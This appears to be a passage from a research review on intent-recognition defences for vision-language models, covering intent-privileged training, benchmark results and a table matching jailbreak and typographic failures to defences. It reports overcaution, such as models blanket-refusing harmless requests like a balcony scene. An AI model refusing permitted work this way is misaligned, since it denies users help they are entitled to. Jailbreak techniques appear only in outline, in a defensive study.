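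The researchers tested whether a correct statement of a request's intent would change a model's answer. They copied statements from Intent-FT models into the prompts of models without that training, using rewritten requests that had previously succeeded. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted nearly all of these requests and Llama resisted many, but the statements helped Qwen much less. Stating the intent can therefore influence a model's answer, but it doesn't determine it.

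It is harder to tell how much the stated intent affects the answer in the Intent-FT models themselves. Their training always followed a harmful intent with a safe answer, so a model might state the intent and refuse because it has recognised the harm, without the statement causing the refusal. Replacing the statement with a false, harmless one would test this. If the model then complied, the stated intent would be controlling the answer.

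### When the stated intent is wrong

In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in the opposite direction. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B descriptions of the user's intent from an existing dataset. Many of these included motives that neither the image nor the text supported, or described an ambiguous request as harmful. The researchers also wrote their own notes, based only on evidence in the image and text.

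| Notes given to the model | Answers both safe and helpful (%) | Refusals in the first sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Existing descriptions of intent | 11.7 | 45.0 |
| Evidence-based notes | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| Evidence-based notes from a different input | 23.3 | 17.1 |

The existing descriptions more than tripled refusals, so a stated intent affects the answer even when that intent is wrong. Notes about a different request did not help (last row), which suggests that the content of the notes matters. A model that always followed its stated intent would therefore be safer only if its statements were accurate.

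Four prompts produce the evidence-based notes. The first describes the image without the question, and the second interprets the question without the image. The third combines their outputs and lists what remains unknown, and the fourth checks the result. Under the instructions, a sensitive topic, a private-looking place or an ambiguous phrase is not enough by itself to establish harmful intent.

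Two papers differ on how to treat a user who shows the model a painting on a wall and asks which brush to use to add content. Na and colleagues present the example as a success for SIA, because the model inferred that the user might want to deface the artwork. Deng and colleagues treat the request as ambiguous, since the user may be editing a digital copy or have permission to paint. Their trained model suggested brushes for digital work and warned against touching the original without authorisation.

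### Training with intent notes, then removing them

Deng and colleagues use the notes only in training, a method they call intent-privileged training. Two copies of a model see the same image and request, but only the first, the teacher, receives the notes. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σₓ qₜ(x) ln(qₜ(x) / pₜ(x)),

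where T is the number of tokens in the answer, and qₜ(x) and pₜ(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token x at position t. Suppose the teacher gives 0.8 to a word that begins conditional advice and 0.2 to one that begins a refusal, while the student gives 0.4 and 0.6. That position contributes 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3), or about 0.33, and training reduces this by making the student more likely to offer the advice.

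The training used 1,447 safety examples and 2,500 ordinary conversations. The trained model answers without notes or an extra safety step. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated both fully safe and helpful. VLGuard is a standard safety-training dataset.

| Benchmark | Original model | VLGuard training | Existing descriptions of intent | Evidence-based notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
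| SIUO and HoliSafe | 43.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| BeaverTails-V | 31.0 | 8.5 | 35.5 | 49.0 |
| MSSBench | 39.0 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| MOSSBench | 29.3 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 34.1 |

MOSSBench tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look sensitive, so the improvement there strongly suggests that evidence-based notes did not simply make the model more cautious. Training on the existing descriptions of intent reduced the score to less than half the original. The VLGuard model's low scores probably reflect blanket refusals. In one example, it refused to suggest ways to use a balcony in a dramatic scene.

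A score of 34.1% on MM-SafetyBench means that 65.9% of answers failed, but some of these may have been plain refusals, which fail because they offer no useful alternative. This measure suits ambiguous requests, but it can penalise reasonable refusals of clearly harmful ones.

The gains were smaller on a LLaVA model, ranging from 0.5 to 8.2 points. The ordinary conversations helped preserve other abilities. Qwen's combined score on two general tests rose from 53.3 to 54.5 with them, but fell to 46.1 without them.

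### Matching the defence to the failure

The papers proposing these intent-based methods do not test them on classic typographic attacks, which contain no harmful request to recognise. SIA might help a little because it begins with a caption, and describing the picture reduced such errors in LLaVA. Any benefit would come from reading the image better rather than from recognising intent better.

Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that models differ so much in their weaknesses that a fix for one may not work on another. The table is therefore a guide to what to try first. Some of its entries are inferred from how the methods work, not from direct tests.

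| Failure | Defence that fits | Defence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading word makes the model misidentify an object | QuISE, or switching off text-reading heads if the task never needs text | Better intent recognition or stronger refusal, because the user's request is harmless and the model has misread the picture |
| The model misses harm that comes from combining text and picture | SIA or intent-privileged training | ECSO, because the answer may look harmless by itself |
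| Rewording hides the purpose of a typed request | Intent-FT | A prompt asking for the intent, because the model may repeat the attacker's story |
| The model recognises the harm but still helps | HARC for typed jailbreaks, or JRS-Rem or ECSO when an image weakens refusal | Only asking the model to state the intent, because it may state it correctly and still comply |
| The model answers a harmful request written in an image | ECSO, if the language model would refuse the same request as text | QuISE, because its edited copies would probably give different answers and it would return the original one |
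| The model refuses a harmless request on a sensitive topic | Intent-privileged training with evidence-based notes | More training on refusals, or descriptions of intent that assume the worst |
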